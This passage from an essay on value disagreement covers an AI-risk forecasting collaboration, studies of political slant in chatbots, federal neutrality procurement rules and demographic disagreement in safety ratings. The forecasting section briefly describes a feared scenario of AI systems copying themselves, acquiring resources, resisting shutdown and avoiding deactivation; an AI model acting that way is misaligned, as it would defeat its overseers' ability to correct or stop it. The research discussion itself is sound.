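The forecasting project grew out of a 2022 tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

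Some readers thought that the two sides had not engaged closely enough, or that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration to find out what evidence would narrow the dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and others came from the wider effective altruism community.

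The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Members | Median hours | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
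| Concerned | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion accounted for little of even this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

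Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. Members of opposite groups met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and summarised each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics knew that the concerned group expected AI systems with very different goals to seek resources and resist shutdown, and the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it extremely hard to kill everyone. A few participants still felt that the other side had missed the point, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

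### Evidence that would change their forecasts

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. The best one for bringing the groups together was an evaluation result, namely whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

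The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. If METR found no such abilities by the deadline, that participant would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%.

One pair of participants began 22.7 percentage points apart. If models were found to have these abilities, the gap would widen to 30.3 points, because the finding would alarm the concerned participant far more than the sceptic. If they were not found to have them, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by their probability and estimated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the pair's disagreement. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing happens, and little from the sceptics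 becoming alarmed.

The groups could also interpret the same result differently. One sceptic pointed out that the models might have all three abilities "only barely", or might have them but never use them to harm anyone. Some of the concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time. For an evaluation to settle a dispute, the two sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass and what a pass would show.

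Each group would be swayed most if people like themselves changed their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. The sceptics gave most weight to whether superforecasters became more worried. Criticism is unlikely to change much when neither side considers the other's experts a good guide to the truth.

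### How much of the dispute was about values

Participants joined the project because of their forecasts, and the organisers did not measure their moral or political aims. The groups did differ in expertise and method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. With these different background assumptions, the groups interpreted the same facts about AI progress differently. The project brought the assumptions into the open, as Longino would hope, but most participants kept theirs and did not become much less confident.

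The groups were closer on what would be bad, and how bad, than their forecasts suggest. Several sceptics said they were worried about AI, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. That can be reasonable under the simple rule for inductive risk. If a missed danger is C times as bad as a false alarm, someone who puts the danger at 20% should hold a system back only if C is above 4, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should do so only if C is above about 830. Anyone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than a delay would therefore hold the system back on either forecast.

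The groups' forecasts were also closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median year of 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

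A later analysis, *Why They Disagree* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It compares arguments about AI risk that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and attributes their disputes to different causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control more than to moral differences. But it covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. Someone with high hopes for AI may find a reassuring assumption easier to accept without mentioning those hopes. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow for influences other than evidence and argument.

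Values may have somewhat influenced the forecasts, but the project is weak evidence about what happens when people with different values criticise one another. It mostly shows that differences in background assumptions are hard to resolve, whatever their source.

### A shared page and a distant forecast

The two studies measured success differently. Shi and colleagues measured the quality of the articles and did not ask whether any editor had changed sides. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far the forecasts moved, and nobody can yet say whether the final forecasts were more accurate than the first. Two Wikipedia editors can write an excellent article on abortion and still disagree about abortion. Similarly, the forecasters converged little, but that does not prove they gained nothing. They produced a detailed list of what each side would count as evidence.

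Still, the editors had two advantages over the forecasters that probably matter. They had to share one page, so a stubborn editor could not publish a rival version beside it, whereas each forecaster could leave with their own number. The editors could also appeal to rules that did not depend on who was right about politics. A conservative and a liberal can agree that a sentence lacks a source, and an administrator can lock the page if they keep reverting each other. Moderators stepped in when the forecasters' discussions became combative, but the forecasters had no rule for how much weight to give an argument with six uncertain steps.

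The forecasters also lacked an early test of the main question. In most adversarial collaborations, as Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) explain in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions. In one example, Bowes (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity…*, opponents who disagreed about how political ideology affects people's willingness to update beliefs on evidence ran two studies in the United States with a total of 6,181 participants. They could collect the relevant data straight away, whereas people have to wait to check a forecast for 2100.

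Short-term predictions are only a partial substitute. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This is a reason to trust both groups' timelines less, but it does little to settle how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2023 project, participants said in advance that many advances in AI capabilities would hardly affect their estimates of the risk.

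Neither study varied these conditions, so the contrast suggests that the conditions help but cannot show how much each contributes. A testable question is probably not enough alone. The immigration teams had a testable question and the same data, but their answers varied widely, and nobody required them to reconcile the differences. For AI evaluators with opposed values, the closest equivalent to a Wikipedia article would be a joint report on a specific test, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They would have to agree in advance how to score a partial success, then sign a single account of what happened.

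## Judging whether chatbot answers are politically slanted

Survey researchers can ask people which party they support, whereas Shi and colleagues had to infer Wikipedia editors' politics from the pages they edited. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked this question in a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and found that Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant in nearly all of them. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests that used AI models as judges. The US government now requires "ideological neutrality" in the LLMs it buys.

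### Ten thousand raters of known politics

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, comparing answers against each other without knowing which model wrote them. Many studies of safety ratings sort raters by age, gender or ethnicity. Party affiliation is a more direct measure of value commitments, but still a coarse one, since one Republican may care mostly about taxes and another about abortion.

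Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters from both parties judged nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were close to neutral on average. Elon Musk's company xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output, but raters from both parties judged its models the second most left-leaning.

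One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favour of abolition, on the grounds that an execution cannot be undone. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters judged it left-leaning. An opponent of the death penalty could easily overlook these omissions, but a supporter would look for those arguments first.

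The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and raters, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them.

Hall's late 2025 essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a second round with models released by the end of that summer. This time raters judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Each party rated answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did, but both rated answers without a slant highest for quality. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser on unrelated matters to Meta, which develops its own LLMs. That is a financial interest rather than a value commitment, and it had limited scope to influence the scores because raters didn't see the models' names.

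### Why agreement across parties counts for more

If a thousand Republicans agree that an answer leans left, it may lean left, or Republicans may share an assumption that makes balanced answers look left-wing. Asking another thousand Republicans won't help show which. Asking Democrats can help, because sympathy for the left should make them less likely to notice a left-wing slant.

Suppose that when an answer is balanced, there is a 40% chance that most Republicans will see a left-wing slant in it and a 10% chance that most Democrats will. If the two parties make their mistakes for unrelated reasons, the chance that both will see a slant that isn't there is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. Most of the drop from 40% to 4% comes from adding the Democrats' verdict, which goes against their own side.

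The 4% figure assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, and they may not be. Americans of both parties have heard for years that technology companies lean left, and raters who expect a slant may find one even when they don't know whose model they are reading. The raters also worked separately, as the immigration teams did, so the study combined opposed judgements without the two sides criticising each other's.

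Agreement about slant also does not establish whether an answer is accurate. When the evidence favours one party's position, an accurate answer may look slanted to everyone. Hall accepts this, and told Harrison that what users find neutral may be factually wrong. Most of the 30 questions concern competing values, which limits the problem in this study. It would be much more serious in a survey about vaccines or the causes of climate change. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and he says readers might take a plain statement of fact as a sign of bias.

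### A scoring rule that rewards agreement between opponents

The social network X uses a formula to find judgements that people with opposed views share. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system does not rank notes by their average rating. It models each rating as

rating = μ + r + i + (v × w),

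where μ is the general mean of all ratings, r is a rater term (some people are generous), i is an item term for the note, v is the rater's viewpoint score and w is the note's viewpoint score. When v and w have the same sign, the rater and the note are on the same side and the product raises the predicted rating. When the signs differ, it lowers it. The system estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about politics, and it rewards notes with a high item term. The item term measures the approval that is left after the formula has accounted for people liking what suits their side.

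The same rule could score chatbot answers. Suppose 80 left-wing raters (v = −1) and 20 right-wing raters (v = +1) each rate two answers as fair (1) or not (0). Let μ be 0.5 and every rater term be zero.

| Answer | Left-wing raters who call it fair | Right-wing raters who call it fair | Simple average | Viewpoint score (w) | Item term (i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 0.78 | −0.425 | 0.025 |
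| B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

For answer A, the formula has to give 0.95 for the left-wing raters and 0.10 for the right-wing ones. The midpoint of those two figures is 0.525, so the item term is 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025, and the viewpoint score accounts for the 0.425 on either side. Both groups give B the same rating, so its viewpoint score is zero and its item term is 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20. A simple average puts A first, and the Community Notes rule puts B first. (The real system also penalises large values when it fits the numbers, which this example leaves out.)

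The two rankings differ only because left-wing raters outnumber right-wing ones by four to one. With 50 of each, A's simple average would fall to 0.525 and B would win under either method. The rule is therefore most useful where raters choose to take part, as on X or among users who click a thumbs-up button. It would change less in a survey with a balanced sample.

Its weakness is that it can discard a correct judgement that only one side makes. Suppose answer A is an accurate summary of well-established research that most people on the right reject. The ratings and the item term of 0.025 would be the same. The formula cannot distinguish an answer that favours the left from an accurate one that the right dislikes. The same would happen with the parties reversed. Answer B could also repeat a mistake that both sides make.

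Training a model to maximise the item term might also teach it to be bland. Hall recalls that in February 2024 somebody asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Raters from both parties would presumably have rejected that answer, and Google soon fixed it. Evasion is harder to catch on subjects where one party objects to the facts, because a vague reply may get better cross-party ratings than an accurate one.

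### Developers that test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics from five political angles ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI took its standard of objectivity from its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. An answer loses marks if it dismisses the user's politics, amplifies them, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers one side more fully than the other, or refuses to engage without a reason the Model Spec accepts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers, and OpenAI used its own reference answers to check the grader's accuracy.

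On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

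Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. The main score measures even-handedness, which means engaging with both requests in similar depth and with evidence of similar strength. Two other scores measure whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

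| | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined slant | Each rater | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who judged the answers | 10,007 Americans of known party | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models as a check |
| What counts as a good answer | One that raters don't find slanted | One that meets OpenAI's rules for objectivity | Equal help for both sides |

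Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test in the same year that Hall's raters judged Grok the most left-leaning model. Both results could be right, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour the left when answering a plain question. Which of these matters more depends partly on one's values.

The companies' definitions settle other such questions before grading starts. Both companies treat refusals as a fault, but someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of political persuasion would give a model credit for declining to write the essays. OpenAI penalises a model for stating political opinions as its own, though some users might prefer a model whose leanings are visible. It also requires balance only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and people with different politics often disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate.

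Anthropic checked whether the choice of grader mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic presents this as evidence that models are more consistent than people. But both models applied the same company's instructions, so their agreement resembles agreement among people who share the same values. The post does not give the human graders' politics. If their politics differed, some of their extra disagreement might reflect those differences, which a test of slant should record.

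The models' disagreements were also informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest, over Llama 4, to answers that said only that an issue was complex and that people have different perspectives. GPT-5 sometimes accepted these answers as even-handed, but Claude did not.

Test conditions can also determine the result, whatever anyone's values. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a Washington Post test that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. Using the Post's instructions produced similar results. Removing the limit of 30 words per answer, which left little room for opposing arguments, lowered the left-only share to 62%, and removing all the instructions lowered it to 34%.

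Hall objects to the developers' tests because models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans in his team's research, and because the public is unlikely to trust companies that mark their own work. He suggested that Anthropic and others add ratings from users and independent organisations to their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again relied on a Claude grader and the same 1,350 pairs. The new model scored 98.3% for even-handedness without special instructions, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. With scores so close to the maximum, the test can show little further improvement, and people of known politics have yet to confirm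 that it detects all the slant in the model's answers.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (July 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

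The order mostly treats fairness as freedom from values, meaning that an answer is fair if the developer has kept political judgement out of it. The survey suggests a different idea, robustness across values, where an answer is fair if people with opposed politics can each accept it by their own standards. The survey also partly supports the order, since even Democrats saw the left-wing slant that worries the administration.

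Freedom from values is a hard standard to apply to a question like the death penalty, because any answer of reasonable length includes some considerations and leaves out others. The executive order also takes a side by naming diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it considers distorting. In Hall's second round, raters judged an Amazon model's answer on the death penalty to be fairly right-leaning. An official looking for DEI would have no reason to flag that answer, but a panel drawn from both parties might.

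Robustness across the two parties doesn't rule out slant, because Democrats and Republicans share many assumptions, such as those about America's role abroad. An answer that relied on one of them could satisfy both parties and still look slanted to a reader in another country. A neutral tone can also favour the status quo, as Hall acknowledges.

A White House budget office memo of December 2025 tells agencies to write the order's principles into new LLM contracts and to make it possible to end a contract if the vendor won't correct a violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The Pentagon issued its own templates on October 20, 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that these give a contractor 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules.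 The vendor can therefore reply to the criticism, but its critic is also a customer who can penalize it, so the arrangement is far from Longino's tempered equality.

Critics had more success with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. MeriTalk reported that the agency's draft clause of March 2026 would have let the government run automated tests for ideological content and suspend systems that failed. After two rounds of public comment, the GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said that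 phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

The revision is a clear case of uptake of criticism, though differences in values were only one possible cause. Civil liberties groups feared political abuse, a specialist in procurement law thought the requirement unworkable, and technology companies had sales at stake. The GSA could not drop the principles entirely, because the president's order still binds it.

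The GSA could address McSherry's worry when applying the clause by showing disputed outputs to Democrats and Republicans who don't know which company made them. It would act only on outputs that both groups call ideological. This would make it harder for officials to punish a vendor for its politics, but they would also have to ignore some justified complaints about, for example, a subtle insult to one party's voters that only those voters recognise.

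## Safety ratings from different groups: information or noise

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall knew which party each of their raters supported. Researchers who collect safety ratings usually record age, gender and ethnicity instead, and that makes disagreement harder to interpret. Someone who calls a picture harmful when most others don't may hold a value commitment that makes the harm easier to see, or they may be tired, careless or answering a different question.

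### A thousand borderline pictures

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. They recruited paid raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. After excluding careless raters, they had 31,980 responses from 637 people, about 32 responses for each of 1,000 images.

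The pictures came from an earlier contest to red-team image generators with innocent-looking prompts. Of the 1,000, 450 raised a question of bias, 300 were sexual and 250 were violent. Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures that trained safety raters had earlier disagreed about, so disagreement in DIVE is probably higher than in an ordinary batch. Each rater saw about 50 pictures with their prompts and scored each one twice, for harm to themselves and for harm to others, from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

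The precedent was a dataset of chatbot conversations that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) presented in *DICES Dataset*. Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation, but in one part of DICES, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, which gave researchers enough ratings to compare groups.

Groups in DIVE differed slightly on average. If you pick one Black and one White rater at random, the chance that the Black rater gives the higher score for personal harm is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance is 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps by ethnicity and gender narrowed when raters judged harm to others.

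### Five ratings from one group, five from everyone else

Small average differences can still change verdicts on borderline pictures. To find out how often, Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings of each picture from one group, such as South Asian raters, and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and called the picture unsafe if the average passed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pictures on which the two verdicts differed in the same direction in at least half of the draws.

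The South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias pictures (5% to 6% of the 450) that the other raters would probably have passed. White raters would have passed 17 that everyone else flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men passed, as well as most of those that men flagged. Age made little difference for sexual or violent pictures.

The "at least half the time" rule removes much of the effect of random sampling. Suppose both sets of raters judge a picture alike, so that five ratings drawn from either set have the same chance p of passing the threshold. The chance that the group flags the picture and the others don't is then p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, so this would hardly ever happen in 50 or more of 100 draws.

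But the rule can't correct for which raters happened to be recruited. With 32 ratings per picture and five ethnic categories, each category supplied only about six. Repeatedly drawing five of the same six South Asian raters reveals little about how six others would have judged the picture. Rastogi and colleagues could have shuffled the ethnic labels and rerun the simulation to see how many verdicts change when the labels are random. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the 24 to 28 pictures reflect a lasting difference between groups.

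### Three tests for noise

The simplest way to test whether disagreement between raters is noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five raters scored 60 images a second time. Their new scores had an average correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different raters. So some, but not all, of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who saw a pair of texts again changed their scores by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But the correlation between different raters was just 0.445 when they compared the texts' meaning, so they seem to have held stable and different views.

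Asking raters to score the same items again can also show that some disagreement is temporary. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two raters scored 250 texts a second time, each rater's new scores matched the other's new scores better than they matched that rater's own first scores.

Inconsistent raters can change many verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the kind of ratings developers use to train models. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that raters can pass the repeat test while scoring different things. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable scores, and so will someone who always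 takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

When nobody has rated the same item twice, the pattern of disagreement can help distinguish information from noise. The raters in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) labelled political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they disagreed most about whether a text was negative or neutral, which makes sense because criticism in Setswana politics is often indirect. In later batches, disagreement rose across all the labels at once, a sign that the raters had stopped paying attention.

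Another test, from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), divides agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. Agreement is scored from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, perfect agreement. If the resulting index is above 1, members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Dataset | Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
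|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| DICES | Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| DICES | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| DIVE | Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| DIVE | All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| DIVE | All East Asian raters | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

Young Black raters had the highest cohesion of any group in DIVE, but they scored only 0.326, so even they disagreed with one another a lot. Asian women in DICES agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so "Asian women" was a poor description of any shared view.

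Prabhakaran and colleagues tested each index by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles and counting how often a random group scored as high or as low. In DICES, only the index for the nine White men remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These men agreed largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". The index would be the same whether they were missing harms or resisting false alarms. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate good disagreement from bad.

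A real pattern should also help predict judgements that were not used to find it. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model in which each group has its own correct label for an item, and each rater either gives that label or answers carelessly. They trained language models on the cleaned-up labels, then tested the predictions against ratings from a separate set of people. Accounting for demographic groups improved predictions of how polite people would find a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

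Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, predicted how individuals would rate new items in five datasets. Their model, built around demographic groups, did best for every group on toxic comments. It performed worse than a more conventional language model on the DICES conversations, where they judged the influence of demographics to be minimal. For chatbot safety, then, knowing someone's age, gender and ethnicity adds little when predicting that person's ratings.

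### How a majority vote loses a consistent judgement

Most projects reduce their ratings to one verdict by majority vote, which can hide disagreement between groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) gives an example. It groups raters by country, using survey data on whether people there tend to hold traditional or secular values and whether they put more weight on security or self-expression. One item was an angry comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

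Pooling those 13 ratings gives five votes for "offensive" and eight against, so the comment passes. Five careless raters scattered across both groups could have produced the same result by pressing the wrong button. If the five votes had fallen at random, all of them would have landed in the smaller group once in 1,287 times. For a single comment, that is strong evidence against chance. It is weaker here because Saakyan and colleagues picked this comment out of 4,453, and a few such splits could be luck. They estimate that exactly one of their four cultural groups would consider the item unsafe in roughly 10% of cases, or about 3% under a stricter rule.

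Ivey and colleagues simulated a pool in which 80% of raters belonged to one group and 20% to another, with five ratings per item. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting still produced the larger group's label but missed the smaller group's more often. Adding raters makes the smaller group even less likely to win a vote when the groups disagree. Suppose everyone in the smaller group considers a picture unsafe, everyone in the larger group considers it safe, and nobody makes a mistake. The smaller group wins the vote 5.8% of the time with five raters drawn at random from this pool, and 0.4% of the time with 15.

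The majority may still have the better policy. Someone who cares about the freedom to criticise religion would want the comment about the Church to pass, and a rule that blocked whatever any group disliked would block a lot of legitimate argument. But a developer who sees only the verdict "safe" doesn't know that the groups disagreed. Publishing the vote by group would at least show the disagreement.

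### Why more of the same raters don't help

Averaging ratings cancels out unrelated errors but not shared ones, so extra raters help less when their errors are more closely related. For example, polling more Republicans can't settle whether a chatbot's answer leans left, because any bias they share would remain in the average.

Suppose the error in each rating has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. Adding up n ratings gives n variance terms of s² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so

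variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For ten raters with r = 0.5, this is s²(1 + 4.5)/10, or 0.55s². With r = 0.1, it is s²(1 + 0.9)/10, or 0.19s².

| Raters | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55s² | 0.19s² | 0.10s² |
| 100 | 0.505s² | 0.109s² | 0.01s² |
| Unlimited | 0.5s² | 0.1s² | 0 |

The formula can also be written as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. The first term is the error that raters share, and adding raters doesn't reduce it. At r = 0.5, the average of ten raters is less precise than the average of two independent ones, and adding another 90 like them barely helps.

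Replacing some of the ten raters helps much more than adding others like them. Suppose five are replaced by people who are equally like-minded among themselves, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the remaining five. The average of each five has a variance of 0.6s², and the average of all ten has a variance of 0.3s². Ten raters of two kinds therefore do better than a hundred of one kind. This statistical case for a mixed panel holds whether the raters differ in values, expertise or anything else that makes their errors less alike.

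Mixing raters from different groups doesn't remove a bias that every rater has. If everyone scores harm half a point too low, the average of a million ratings will be half a point too low. Every DIVE rater lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content. People who find violent images hard to look at probably stayed away, and comparing groups within the 637 raters can't show how those people would have rated the images. Raters can also all misread the same instruction, which is why *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns against confusing agreement with correctness.

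The formula also assumes that there is a right answer and that ratings can be wrong about it. That is reasonable if the question is whether a picture contains blood. If people disagree about whether mocking a religion is harmful, a more precise average may only be a better measure of the panel's views, not of how harmful the mockery is.

### Whether a group can stand in for its values

Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but they did not measure the raters' values, and their own figures show that the connection is loose. If a Black rater scores a picture higher than a White rater with probability 0.57, counting ties as half for each, the White rater scores it higher 43% of the time, so group averages can differ while most individual views overlap.

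Saakyan and colleagues compared demographics with culture in eight datasets of safety ratings, including DIVE and part of DICES. Demographics explained about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and so did cultural zone, a grouping of countries whose people gave similar answers in surveys of values. Adding cultural zone improved the statistical fit in six datasets even after adjusting for demographics. It did not improve the fit in DIVE, possibly because all of DIVE's raters lived in two countries.

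Saakyan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which raters' individual moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Their own study can't confirm this because it uses country as a stand-in for individual values, and country is about as weak a stand-in as demographics. The study assigns people the typical values of their country, so an atheist from a religious country counts as traditional.

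Another approach infers people's values from their verdicts. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained simple models to reproduce the majority verdict of each demographic group in DICES. The models consist of readable rules, such as calling a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. Oesterling and colleagues then looked for rules that appeared in one group's model but not in another's.

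In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college degree objected to a chatbot that recommended tea for a cough, but those with a high school education or less did not.

Two groups can have different rules and still condemn the same conversation, as when one group's model flags it for mentioning a weapon and the other's flags it for mentioning a threat. Oesterling and colleagues therefore checked whether a group's unique rules applied to the conversations on which it had disagreed with the other group. The rules usually did, but those of white raters often just gave another description of conversations that both groups had condemned.

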